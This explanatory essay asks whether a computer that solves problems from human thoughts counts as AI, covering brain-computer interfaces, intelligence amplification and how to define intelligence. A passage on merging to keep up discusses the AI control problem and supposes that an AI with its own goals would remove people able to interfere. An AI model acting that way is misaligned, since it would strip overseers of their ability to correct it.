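# Does a computer that solves problems from human thoughts already count as AI? How to define intelligence for debates, laws and forecasts

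## The question and the terms it needs

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) try to build machines that do mental work, while those who work on intelligence amplification try to build machines that make humans better at it. It is usually easy to tell which kind a machine is, but a computer that solves problems from human thoughts is hard to classify.

An engineer has to design a footbridge over a river forty metres wide. The bridge can have no pier in midstream, its deck must hold a crowd, and the town has little money. She only thinks about the problem, without drawing or typing anything. A device records her brain activity, works out what she wants, and a few minutes later displays a finished design with drawings and load calculations. She looks it over and accepts it.

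What in this scene is intelligent? The engineer is, but she did none of the designing. Perhaps the device is, or perhaps only the two together are. The same facts allow us to describe her equally well as an engineer with a new instrument or as a client who states what she wants and leaves the design to others.

The choice of definition matters a good deal because some people who fear that thinking machines will surpass us hope to keep up by joining with them. Elon Musk founded the company Neuralink in 2016 to connect brains to computers, supposedly so that people could control AI systems rather than be dominated by them, as the journalist John Markoff recounts in *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024). This is an alternative to building AI only if the connected computer is not already an AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a computer able to answer thoughts would be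 one.

Lawmakers and forecasters face the same problem. If a statute requires the maker of any AI system to test it before sale, the maker of the footbridge device may argue that the law doesn't apply because it sells a medical implant and some drawing software. If somebody predicted in 2020 that an AI would be designing bridges by 2030, and the device goes on sale in 2029, she will say she was right. Her opponents will say that a human engineer designed the bridge with the device's help.

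### The terms

Artificial intelligence is a machine that does work a person would need to think to do. This definition follows John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky's version, which refers to things that "would require intelligence if done by men".

This definition is wide enough to include the pocket calculator, since long division takes thought when a person does it. Katja Grace, in her notes for a 2014 online *Superintelligence Reading Group* on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, conceded that the line between AI and other software is blurry, but said that AI research tries to reproduce the useful cognitive functions of the brain, by the brain's own methods or by others. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues had raised a related difficulty in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research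 Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the document that gave the field its name. They pointed out that if a machine can check whether an answer is right, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. They wanted to exclude that method and saw that they would need a measure of efficiency to do so. A device that designed a footbridge by trying every arrangement of steel beams until one stood up would satisfy Minsky's formula, but many people would hesitate to call it intelligent.

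Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at about human level or above. A device that only designs footbridges is not AGI, even if it designs them very well. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and what the level is. Grace listed some of the unsettled questions: whether the machine must match a person at any cost or at the cost of hiring one, which people it must match, and whether it counts if it replaces nearly everyone by doing worse work more cheaply. "General-purpose AI" differs from AGI because it sets no required level of performance. *International AI safety report 2025* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) uses the term for systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and translating.

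According to Grace's notes, Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every field of interest. Because this definition is not limited to machines, a person with enough help might qualify, if the help counts as part of the person.

Intelligence amplification means using machines to make a person more capable, rather than building a machine that thinks on its own. The footbridge device needs a brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into signals a computer can use, or the reverse. Surgeons already implant such interfaces in a few patients. The device also needs a decoder, which works out from the signal what the engineer means, and a solver, which turns the stated problem into a design. Even a perfect decoder would produce only a clear description of the river, the crowd and the budget, and the solver would still have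 to design the bridge.

Finally, a tool answers or acts when asked and pursues no goal beyond the request, while an agent chooses actions over time to reach a goal. The device in the scene is a tool because it delivers the drawings and stops. If the engineer had thought "get a bridge built here" and the machine had commissioned a survey, ordered the steel and followed up with the contractor for months, it would be an agent.

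### Extending people or replacing them

The idea of connecting a person directly to a machine is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, described an imaginary desk called the memex, where the owner could keep a whole library on microfilm and link any item to any other. Towards the end of the essay, he wondered whether one might intercept the nerve impulses that travel down a typist's arm to her fingers. He found the idea suggestive but made no predictions from it.

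Ten years later, McCarthy and his colleagues set out the other programme in a proposal for a two-month study by ten men. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. One aim was to make machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans", with no mention of a person guiding them.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped for a partnership between people and computers that would fall between AI and what an earlier writer had called the "mechanically extended man", whose machines extend his reach or sharpen his sight while he supplies all the direction. Licklider's model was the partnership between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose members are unlike. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do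 the routine work in between.

He had some evidence about how large that middle was. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. To compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech in noise, he needed several hours of calculation to put them into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. But his findings explain why he thought a machine could help so much without doing anything he would have called thinking.

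The engineer in the footbridge scene keeps only some of the jobs that Licklider reserved for people. She sets the goal, with a few conditions, and judges the result. He also expected people to frame the hypotheses and think of the mechanisms, and she does neither. The computer's share of the work now includes the whole design, which no one in 1960 would have called clerical. Licklider also observed that we tell a computer what steps to follow but tell a person what goal to reach. The engineer gives her device a goal, as she would a colleague. Licklider expected computers to become able to work from goals, and thought the early programs that worked out their own procedures had so far shown only that this was possible.

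Licklider also didn't think the partnership would last forever. A program on an IBM 704 was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar mistakes, and he was content to concede the distant future to machines alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He estimated that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He saw amplification as a period on the way to AI, and he expected it to be the most creative period in history.

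Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) reprinted Bush's memex passage and went into much more detail. Its argument opens with an example that complements the footbridge. An architect sits at a screen three feet across, with a pointer and a small keyboard, and designs a building on a steep hillside. He has already thought up several layouts. He enters a six-inch slab floor and twelve-inch concrete walls, looks at the result, shifts the structure five feet and looks again. The computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", warns him that one window will reflect the sun into drivers' eyes between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The clerk does a great deal of calculation, but every idea about the building comes from the architect.

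Engelbart's definition also reflects this difference. He wrote that augmenting the intellect means increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. His architect understands the building better with each pass, whereas the engineer receives a solution and may understand her river no better than before. Her case counts as augmentation only if a solution is enough without understanding.

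Engelbart attributed amplified intelligence to the whole system of a person and the language, artefacts and methods in which that person has trained. He had at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he said came from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, because he did not plan to make anyone cleverer. He accepted it once he decided that the intelligence belonged to the whole system. To show how much the artefacts matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower, larger and less precise, and he suggested that a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have kept different records and perhaps had different thoughts.

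The view that intelligence always belongs to the whole system is attractive but settles less than it seems to, because it makes the engineer and her device intelligent together, and also a client and the architect she hires. Engelbart noted that in this sense people have been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries. But he also distinguished more finely between processes that happen wholly inside the person, those that an artefact carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two. Writing a long memo with pencil and paper is composite throughout. In the footbridge scene, the person frames the problem and the artefact produces the design, and the two processes hardly mix.

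By the early 1960s, each of the two programmes had a Pentagon-funded laboratory, on either side of Stanford University. McCarthy set out to build a thinking machine within a decade, while Engelbart wanted to extend the human mind. Markoff calls their visions diametrically opposed, but points out that a person with an amplified mind does the work of several, so amplification also reduces the need for people. He now sees the two traditions merging, with ordinary language as the interface.

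The sharpest statement of the contrast came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one may reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent;
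- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification, in contrast to AI, and thought them probably much easier. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human being, so adding to one ought to be simpler than working out what we are and then constructing it. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) still listed amplification as a separate path.

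The footbridge device is hard to place on this list. Its intimate interface suggests amplification, but whether its user can "reasonably" be considered superhumanly intelligent is the point in dispute. The AI route requires a computer that is awake, and a machine could presumably design footbridges without being awake in any sense. Vinge also expected advances in AI to find uses in amplification, and vice versa, so he did not treat the routes as fully separate.

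In the magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge also complained that the decision-support programs of the day were too much like oracles. They gave the user information, but he wanted the user to guide them as well. The footbridge device is this kind of oracle. In the same version, Vinge thought that a direct link to the brain would be of great use to stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. That is about a dozen characters of text a second, faster than most people type, so the engineer could send the whole request in well under a minute.

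He had hoped to find that amplification was safer, but he could not say that it was. Amplified individuals might keep their ancestors' competitive instincts and form "a rather sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. So even the writer who drew the line most clearly did not claim that amplification guaranteed safety.

The models of late 2026 can solve hard mathematics and programming problems from a typed request, often ones that would take a skilled person a day or more. An engineer can already type in the details of her river, crowd and budget and ask one of these models for help. The scene differs mainly in that the computer takes the request from her thoughts.

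## The argument that a computer answering thoughts is already an AI

Someone who thinks that the footbridge device is already an AI can argue for it in a few steps:

1. The engineer states a problem in thought. Before she can have a design, somebody or something must turn that statement into a solution.
2. She has not done this herself. If she had, she would have nothing left to ask.
3. So the computer does it.
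4. A machine that turns stated problems into solutions is an AI.
5. So the computer is an AI.

If this is right, people who connect themselves to such a computer have built an AI and plugged a person into it.

The five numbered steps support the conclusion that the part of the device that solves problems is an AI, but not that a useful merger of people and machines has to wait for AI. Someone could accept all five steps and still expect implants to make people much more capable long before anyone builds AGI, by some means other than solving their problems for them.

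### Where the steps are weak

People often solve much of a problem by stating it. If the engineer thinks "a steel truss forty metres long and two metres deep; how thick must the members be?", she has already chosen the kind of bridge, and the computer only has to calculate the thickness. If she thinks "a cheap footbridge, here", the computer has to do nearly everything. Step 2 is true in both cases because she leaves part of the problem for the computer to solve, but the argument sets no minimum size for that part.

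Step 3 can fail. Suppose the device sends the engineer's thought to a bridge designer in another town, who draws the plans and sends them back. Then neither the engineer nor the computer has solved the problem. The same is true if the device looks up a standard design that somebody drew years ago. Anyone applying the argument to a real product has to find out where the product's solutions come from.

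The most serious problem is in step 4. Suppose the headset does only arithmetic. The engineer thinks of 347 times 86, and 29,842 appears. She stated the problem and the computer solved it, so by step 4 the headset is an AI. By the same reasoning, so is a pocket calculator. This is consistent with the wide definition of AI, which already includes calculators, but it makes the conclusion almost worthless, because people who hope to merge with machines instead of building AI aren't trying to avoid calculators.

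We may be reluctant to call a calculator an AI partly because calculators are familiar. Martha Pollack, a computer scientist who became president of Cornell University in 2017, complained that as soon as researchers solve a problem, people see the solution as "just another computer system". An essay in The American Scholar quotes her but takes the opposite view, that computers cannot think and are valuable for that very reason. If Pollack is right, we cannot use what impresses us as the standard for AI, because it will change with every success.

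A better version of step 4 is that a machine which solves a wide range of stated problems, at about human level or above, is an AGI. This is true more or less by definition. The thought-driven calculator and the footbridge device fail this test, but a device that could solve any problem the engineer thought of, as well as a competent person would, would pass. People disagree about how to measure generality, but no plausible measure would put the calculator in the same category as this last device.

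The argument works with that change, but it then applies to far fewer machines. Whether a particular device counts as AI therefore depends on whether the computer does the solving and whether it can solve many kinds of problem.

### The brain makes no difference

None of the argument's steps depends on the engineer's brain activity. If she types her problem instead of thinking it, the computer still has to solve it, and the reasons for or against calling it an AI are the same.

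niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, made a similar point about what people can do with such devices. A person at a keyboard can probably carry out every operation that a person with an implant can, only more slowly. So "merging", as most of its advocates describe it, is just faster interaction.

We can therefore check any such case by asking what we would call the same solver if people typed their requests to it. Someone's view on whether the models of late 2026 are AGI should not change if an implant sends them thoughts instead of typed requests.

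More than a billion people already use computers that answer typed requests, and few of them would say they have merged with a machine.

### Bostrom's version

The closest published argument is in chapter 2 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), though it starts from a different question, whether brain implants could make healthy people superintelligent. Bostrom doubted they could, partly because the surgery is dangerous. Electrodes can slip or cause infections and bleeding. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group at speaking fluently, naming colours and remembering words. A healthy person would accept such risks only for a very large gain, and Bostrom could not see where that gain would come from.

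Bostrom argues that a cable into the head would mostly bring in what we could have read from a screen. The eye can already send nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain, which has a large area of cortex that specialises in getting meaning out of them. Even if we could easily bring in more data, we would hardly think or learn any faster, because the slow part is making sense of it. To speed that up, we would have to upgrade almost the whole brain. That would take a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom says is "just another way of saying artificial general intelligence". Anyone who had one would not need surgery, because the computer would work as well in a metal case as in a skull.

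Bostrom claimed that an implant able to make us *much* more intelligent would have to contain an AGI, not that every computer able to answer a thought is an AI. A calculator is not a counterexample to his claim, because the implant would do the work of almost the whole brain and so would already handle a wide range of problems.

Bostrom also thought that the interface itself might need AI. Each brain represents concepts in its own way, so a device that carried thoughts directly from one brain to another would have to find out, in real time, which pattern of firing in the second brain means the same as a given pattern in the first. He judged this problem to be probably "AI-complete", meaning that whoever solved it could also build a general AI. If he was right, a device whose decoder could read any thought, not just digits, could contain an AI even if its solver was only a calculator.

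In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, a reply to people who invest in consumer brain implants, mdserruya claims that more data would not mean more thinking. As evidence, he points out that bonobos and humans take in and put out information at effectively the same rate. A fast connection is therefore clearly not enough to make a mind capable, but the comparison doesn't show whether a human brain would do better with a faster connection.

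The weakest point in Bostrom's passage is the move from upgrading part of the brain to upgrading almost all of it. He himself described a counterexample, an implant that had no general intelligence but improved rats' memory. It read signals from a dozen or two electrodes in one area of the hippocampus, learned to tell two memories apart ("left lever" and "right lever"), and passed the signal to the next area. This restored the rats' memory when the normal connection was blocked, and an especially clear signal could raise their performance above normal. Bostrom doubted that the method would scale to many memories, and he wondered whether the subjects would still gain anything if, unlike rats, they could use pen and paper.

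People could also copy the brain's functions one at a time. A commenter on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a guide to the book in diagrams, imagined a period when engineers could reproduce only some parts of the brain, and a mixture of brain and machine would work better than either one alone. The commenter expected the machine's share to grow until the brain was a tiny fraction of the whole, so the objection is to Bostrom's timing, not to the outcome he expects.

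### Whether AI has to come first

In October 2014 Grace's online reading group reached Bostrom's passage. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, the notes for that session, one participant who had done doctoral work on brain-computer interfaces endorsed every word Bostrom had written about them. Several others thought Bostrom had dismissed the interfaces too quickly.

One of them said that Bostrom had focused on the wrong direction of information flow. We take in a great deal of information through our eyes but put out orders of magnitude less by typing, writing or drawing, so an implant should be most useful for getting information out of the head. Such an implant may also be easier to build. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on brain implants, Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, said that reading signals out of the brain seems much easier than writing them in.

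Output is slow, but a faster channel might not help much. If the engineer's request runs to two hundred words and she types fifty words a minute, a perfect implant would save her four minutes on a job that might take a human designer weeks. A novelist who types a hundred words a minute could produce a book of 60,000 words in ten hours if she already knew what to write. Matt Angle, in *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI*, written for the implant maker Paradromics, accepts that human thought and behaviour produce only about 10 to 50 bits a second. He still thinks high-resolution implants are worth building, because they might offer richer experience and bodily control.

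The speed of the channel matters for some tasks. Readers of the diagram guide discussed whether a chess player working with a laptop would benefit from a direct link to it. One guessed that the link would make very little difference in an ordinary game but would help somewhat in bullet chess, where each player has only a minute or so for the whole game. That seems right, because a faster channel helps when stating the problem takes a large share of the total time.

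In any case, faster output does not touch the numbered argument, since the computer still has to solve whatever problem reaches it.

Another objection in the reading group was that boring upgrades would help a great deal. One participant wanted the equivalent of a notepad in the head, which would be enough to pass many tests, remember people's names and find the car. Another said that just remembering everything one had read would amplify intelligence at least tenfold, and that searching the web from a phone instead of sitting down at a computer had already made a significant difference. A sceptic replied that most of these benefits are already available, but people do not bother with them. Writing down where you parked takes perhaps thirty seconds a day. Notes would help in a test, but examiners forbid them because they would defeat the test's purpose.

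The advocate of boring upgrades claimed that an Excel spreadsheet in the head was probably enough to get top marks in any standardised test. The critic replied that we can already try this by giving a weak student a laptop, a spreadsheet full of data and some extra time, and she will still do badly at reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The advocate then added to the spreadsheet a dictionary, a store of old questions with answer templates, rules for spotting wrong options, and a program to recognise each type of logic problem. The critic pointed out that Excel includes a full programming language, so it could hold a narrow AI that "solves the test for her", but that this was no longer what they were arguing about.

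This exchange illustrates the numbered argument. When the spreadsheet only stored facts, the student had to solve the problem herself, and it didn't help her enough. It gave her enough help only once it was doing the solving. A spreadsheet that does part of the work can still be useful, but each improvement that made success more certain also moved some of the work from the student to the software.

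The notepad is an exception to the conclusion about timing. Perfect notes would be useful without solving anything, and they could come before AGI, so a useful merger could come before AI. A narrower claim is still plausible, which is that no implant will let people match an AGI until someone can build one.

A third participant objected to how the possibilities had been divided. They said that AI, improved tools, brain-computer interfaces, better institutions and better training form a space that is "complicated and hard to divide", and that what actually happens will probably be messy. If so, even a strong deductive argument about each route is weak evidence about the future, because events may not follow any of them. This is a good objection to confident forecasts, but it matters less when judging whether a particular device is AI, because we can inspect what the device does, however it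 was developed.

Events so far support Bostrom's view. When Neuralink said in March 2024 that its first patient, a man paralysed in all four limbs, could play video games with his mind, anyone with a browser could already type a problem into a language model on a computer or phone and get an answer.

Even supporters of merging have expected AGI to arrive first. The essay *We have to Upgrade* (2023) argued that humans have no good future unless they become superintelligent too. Its writer guessed that AGI was three or four years away, that people would lose control of it two or three years after that, and that the upgrade would take about fifteen years. One commenter put the chance of an upgrade in fifteen years at essentially zero, since safety testing alone could take that long even if someone already had a prototype that worked on chimpanzees. Another had begun a neuroscience PhD to enhance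 human intelligence, hoping for results in 15 to 30 years, but after seeing the obstacles decided that 50 to 75 years was more likely and left to work on machine learning. These are individual guesses, but they come from people who wanted the upgrade to come first.

Another reason to expect AI first does not depend on predicted dates. To build a very good brain-computer interface, researchers would have to understand how the brain represents and processes thoughts. Bostrom believed that this knowledge would lead directly to AI modelled on the brain. If so, progress towards merging with computers would also be progress towards AI, and AI researchers could use each discovery immediately, without surgery or clinical trials.

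### Merging in order to keep up

The best-known advocates of merging do not claim that it would let us do without AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he envisions human and artificial intelligence merging. He can accept every step of the numbered argument, because he expects the AI to exist and wants us to merge with it.

Musk takes a similar position. According to Fortune (2024), he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Neuralink's long-term goal is to improve the symbiosis of humans and AI by letting people communicate much faster. Otherwise, he said, AI will get "bored" waiting for us to produce a few bits a second. Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies, reports his estimate that a person typing communicates about 10 bits a second and a computer a trillion. He suggested that a high-bandwidth link might solve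 both "the control problem and the usefulness problem", meaning how people can keep control of AI and how they can remain useful alongside it.

So merging can be an "alternative" in two senses. It might let people get the benefits of AI without building one, but the repaired argument refutes this for any implant that solves problems of every kind. Or it might keep people from being left behind by an AI that exists anyway. The argument does not refute this second hope, which needs a different answer.

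In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we can't. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T Ford. A cyborg horse that can keep up with a racing car is possible in principle, they say, but nobody could have built one before the racing car or around the same time, even with a twenty-year head start on the first mass-market car. They add that if a person with an implant could control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

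The comparison is fair for implants that improve the brain itself. Musk might reply that he wants to connect the horse to the car, which would be much easier than building a faster horse. But a horse strapped to a Model T keeps up with other Model Ts only because of the engine. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Carl Shulman (2023) expected that cognitive enhancements might let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months. Then, as the AI part improved and the brain did not, the combination would be "basically" an AI system. Step 3 of the argument applies here too, and the computer's share of the solving would grow every month.

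A person linked to an AI might still control it. This is what Musk means by solving the control problem, and it is the strongest reason for wanting a merger, but it is doubtful for two reasons. First, a faster link gives people only a fixed advantage. As niplav points out, if the link makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI is twice as capable. Second, an AI with its own goals would have a reason to remove a person who could interfere with them. Shulman added that people should not give an AI access to human brains unless they trust it, and that an AI that is really trying to help would understand speech perfectly well, which makes the link mostly unnecessary.

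The research could still be useful, because an implant might let a person follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice a bad plan in time. After collecting arguments on both sides, niplav rated the research's value for AI safety about one and a half times higher than before, but still preferred other approaches. Yudkowsky and Soares also want humanity to enhance itself. They hope cleverer people might find a way out of the danger, but don't expect such people to win a race.

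The merging position is hard to judge because its supporters rarely explain what merging is. niplav looked for a clear public account and could not find one. Musk's remarks suggest that merging may not require an implant. The unofficial Musk Wiki's *Merging with AI* quotes him telling Fridman in their 2024 conversation that "you're actually already a cyborg", because your phone and computer form an extra layer on top of your brain. niplav agrees with Musk about what a person can do with a phone, but would say that she is using a machine, whereas Musk says that she has begun to merge with it.

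## Find out whether the disagreement is about the system or the word

Two town council members are arguing about who designed the footbridge. Maria says an AI did. Paul says the engineer did, with an unusually good instrument. Both have watched the engineer work, and they agree about everything they saw. They may still disagree about the device, or only about what to call it.

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that comes entirely from what people mean by a word and disappears once they stop using it. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers retells an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of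 it, then beside it, then behind it.

People can use the same sentence to argue about a word or about the system itself. If Paul suspects that the device sends its problems to a human designer in another town, he and Maria disagree about the device, even though they use the same words as before. So nobody can dismiss "is it AI?" as mere semantics without asking what the people arguing about it believe.

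### The procedure

1. State what the verdict is for.
2. Ban the words "AI" and "intelligent", along with their near synonyms.
3. Have each side restate its claim without them.
4. See what disagreement is left, and try to settle that.

Steps 2 to 4 are what Chalmers calls the method of elimination. The purpose comes first because words sometimes matter. In a Monty Python sketch he cites, a man pays for an argument and complains that he is only getting contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. Similarly, if the councillors want to know whether a law on AI applies to the device, they will have to return to the word and the law's definition of it. They can drop the word if they only have to decide whether to pay a second engineer to check the drawings.

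The ban has to cover related words too. *Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) takes the idea from a party game in which you get your partner to guess a word without saying it. To discuss free will under this rule, Yudkowsky would also give up "choose", "decide" and "responsible". So Maria can't say "smart", "thinks" or "understands", and Paul can't say "instrument" or "just software". They have to describe what an onlooker would see and what happens inside the machine.

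Maria speaks first: "She gave it a width, a load and a budget, and it produced an arch that nobody had drawn before."

Paul suspects that someone had already drawn the footbridge. He thinks the device holds a catalogue of standard footbridges and adjusts the length. They can check this by giving the device a site that no catalogue would cover, such as a sharp bend in the river with soft ground on one bank.

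"And it does nothing without her," Paul says. Maria agrees that somebody has to start it but thinks anybody could. She says the council's clerk could think of the same three conditions and get an equally good bridge. Paul believes that the engineer's training affects her request in ways she doesn't notice, and that she would spot a bad design that the clerk would accept. They can test this too by having the clerk try and asking an outside engineer to mark both designs.

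Maria then says the device could run the whole project. Paul points out that it produces drawings and stops. She checks the manual and agrees that this is true of the present version, but she expects that a programmer could connect it to the suppliers in an afternoon and that it would then order the steel by itself. Paul expects it to get stuck at the first late delivery.

So they still disagree about what the device can solve, whether it needs this particular person, and whether it could act alone. But when Maria tries to restate "it's still really an AI", she can only repeat what she has said about the arch and the clerk. Paul has the same trouble with "it's only an instrument". They can drop both claims, since the council doesn't need them. If Paul is right about the catalogue, other towns have already built this bridge and a light check will do. If Maria is right, it's probably worth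 paying for the second engineer.

Chalmers also gives a way to check whether a surviving disagreement was part of the original one. The test is whether Maria and Paul would agree about the label if they agreed about the catalogue, whichever way the answer came out. If Maria would stop saying "AI" on learning that the device copies, and Paul would start saying it on learning that it doesn't, then they were partly arguing about copying. If Paul would say "instrument" whatever the trial showed, their disagreement about the catalogue is separate from the one about the label, though still worth settling. Facts that bear only on usage, such as a professional body's vote on what "AI" means, don't count here.

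People who get this far sometimes still want to know which of them was right. In Yudkowsky's *Disputing Definitions* (2008), Albert and Barry argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. They agree about everything that happens in the forest, and the dictionary includes both of their meanings of "sound". Yudkowsky suggests that they use "alberzle" for the vibrations and "bargulum" for the experience of hearing. Chalmers keeps the old word and numbers its meanings. For example, AI-1 could mean a machine that does work a person would need to think to do, and AI-2 a machine that does a wide range of such work without help. Maria and Paul can then agree that the device is AI-1 and not AI-2. If Paul still asks which of the two is *really* AI, he is asking how people use the word, which he could learn from a survey. People should agree on the descriptions before they choose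 new labels, because they can argue about a new word just as emptily as about an old one.

The method fails in one case, when the language has no other words for the disputed concept. If "good" were a language's only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this rarely happens in English, and only with very basic concepts. "Intelligent" is probably not one of them, since we can talk about solving, learning and planning instead. "Conscious" is more likely to be one. If Paul's real objection is that the device has no experiences, the ban may leave him unable to state it, but that wouldn't show he is wrong. His objection still has no bearing on whether to check the drawings.

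Banning a word can also reveal that an apparent agreement isn't real. Yudkowsky guessed in *Taboo Your Words* that at least half of any group of futurists would expect AI within thirty years and would congratulate each other on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expect to see without saying "computers" or "think", they might disagree badly. One might expect a program that chats like a person, and another a machine that runs a company.

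### Judging a definition

Somebody has to define the word for use in a law, a forecast or a survey. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced this problem in 1950 with "probability". He called his solution explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves the same purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, he thought such a replacement could be better or worse for a purpose, but not correct or incorrect. He judged it by its similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

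Pei Wang (2019) applied these four requirements to "intelligence" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. We can also apply them to AI-1, the wide definition of AI.

Similarity means that the new concept should fit most of the cases where people used the old one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. We could measure it precisely, but nobody means that by the word. The new concept can still differ from the old one in some cases, and biologists had good reason to stop counting whales as fish. For Wang, a definition of intelligence has to cover an ordinary human being, but it can't depend on having a human body or history, or no machine could ever qualify. It should also leave out programs that only sort lists or do sums, which the wide definition includes, since most people don't call those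 intelligent.

This definition is also inexact. An exact definition settles every realistic case, and Wang warns against defining intelligence with words that are just as vague, such as "thinking". Chen adds that some words change their meaning between people and machines. You can buy more memory for a computer but not for a person, so a definition that relied on "memory" would measure different things in each.

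Carnap called a concept fruitful if it helps us to state general laws. For physicists, temperature in degrees was far more fruitful than "warm". A label for a device is fruitful if it supports further predictions about the device. The wide definition supports hardly any. But if you know that the footbridge device does a wide range of mental work at about human level, you can expect it to handle a road bridge and probably the planning application too.

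Simplicity is Carnap's last requirement, and he wanted a definition to be only as simple as the other three allow. The wide definition does best on this requirement. It is good enough for a first sorting because it leaves out very little that anyone would want to include, but a law that relied on it would cover nearly all software.

Wang admits that the requirements conflict and that researchers weigh them differently. He defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A footbridge device that never learned from experience would presumably not qualify, however good its bridges were. Many people would find that odd. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply by Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. Rapaport (2020),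 in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has defined intelligence but not AI.

Chen used the same four requirements to compare six definitions and preferred one based on the ability to predict, to which he added the ability to benefit from the predictions. Wang had applied the same requirements and chosen a different definition, but Wang was looking for a goal to guide research, while Chen wanted a way to compare people with machines. Carnap's requirements work well for eliminating bad definitions, but to choose among those that remain we have to know what the definition is for.

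### Whether a definition can be neutral

Some researchers think every definition of intelligence involves a value judgement. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. When we call behaviour intelligent, we are partly approving of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having.

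Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgments throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which treats other work, such as looking after one's own parents, as less important. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could go into an average American home and make coffee. A 2023 framework by Meredith Morris and colleagues leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. Morris and colleagues said they wanted a common language for comparing models, but they also rejected purely economic measures because people care about other things too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a definition can include values, but they object when people present these choices as purely technical and when a few large companies make them for everybody else.

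They are right that values influence definitions, but people can still settle on a definition for a stated purpose. Carnap's method allows a word to have several definitions, each for its own use. The council could write a by-law that requires a second check of any "automated design", defined as a design in which no engineer chose the type of structure. This rule puts the safety of people on the bridge ahead of speed and cost, and residents who care more about cost can object. But once the council has adopted the definition, people with different values can look at the records and agree on whether an engineer chose the arch.

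Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this approach deflationary, meaning that people adopt a standard to compare systems consistently, without claiming that it is the only real one. Their complaint that people who begin this way rarely keep to it is a fair warning. The council would be misusing its by-law if it later cited a failed check as proof that machines can't design bridges. It helps to restate the definition's purpose each time one uses it.

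Disagreements about values also remain when words like "intelligent" are banned. Two people may know exactly what a machine can do and still disagree about whether anyone should build it.

The philosopher Peter Strawson had a different objection to Carnap, which was that replacing a vague concept with an exact one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that the vagueness had often created the problem, so nothing of value was lost. Carnap is right for the council, which needs a rule that officials can apply and isn't otherwise interested in the ordinary meaning. But Strawson's objection still holds if the engineer wants to know whether there is another mind in her office, because the by-law won't help her find out.

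### When people withdraw the label

People also change their definitions after a machine has met them. They stop calling a task intelligent once machines can do it, which is known as the AI effect and is what Martha Pollack was complaining about. In explaining the effect, Packt's *always one step ahead* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who said that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". It gives the example of A* search, a pathfinding method that many computer games use. A* was a new AI technique in the 1960s, but programmers now regard it as an ordinary algorithm.

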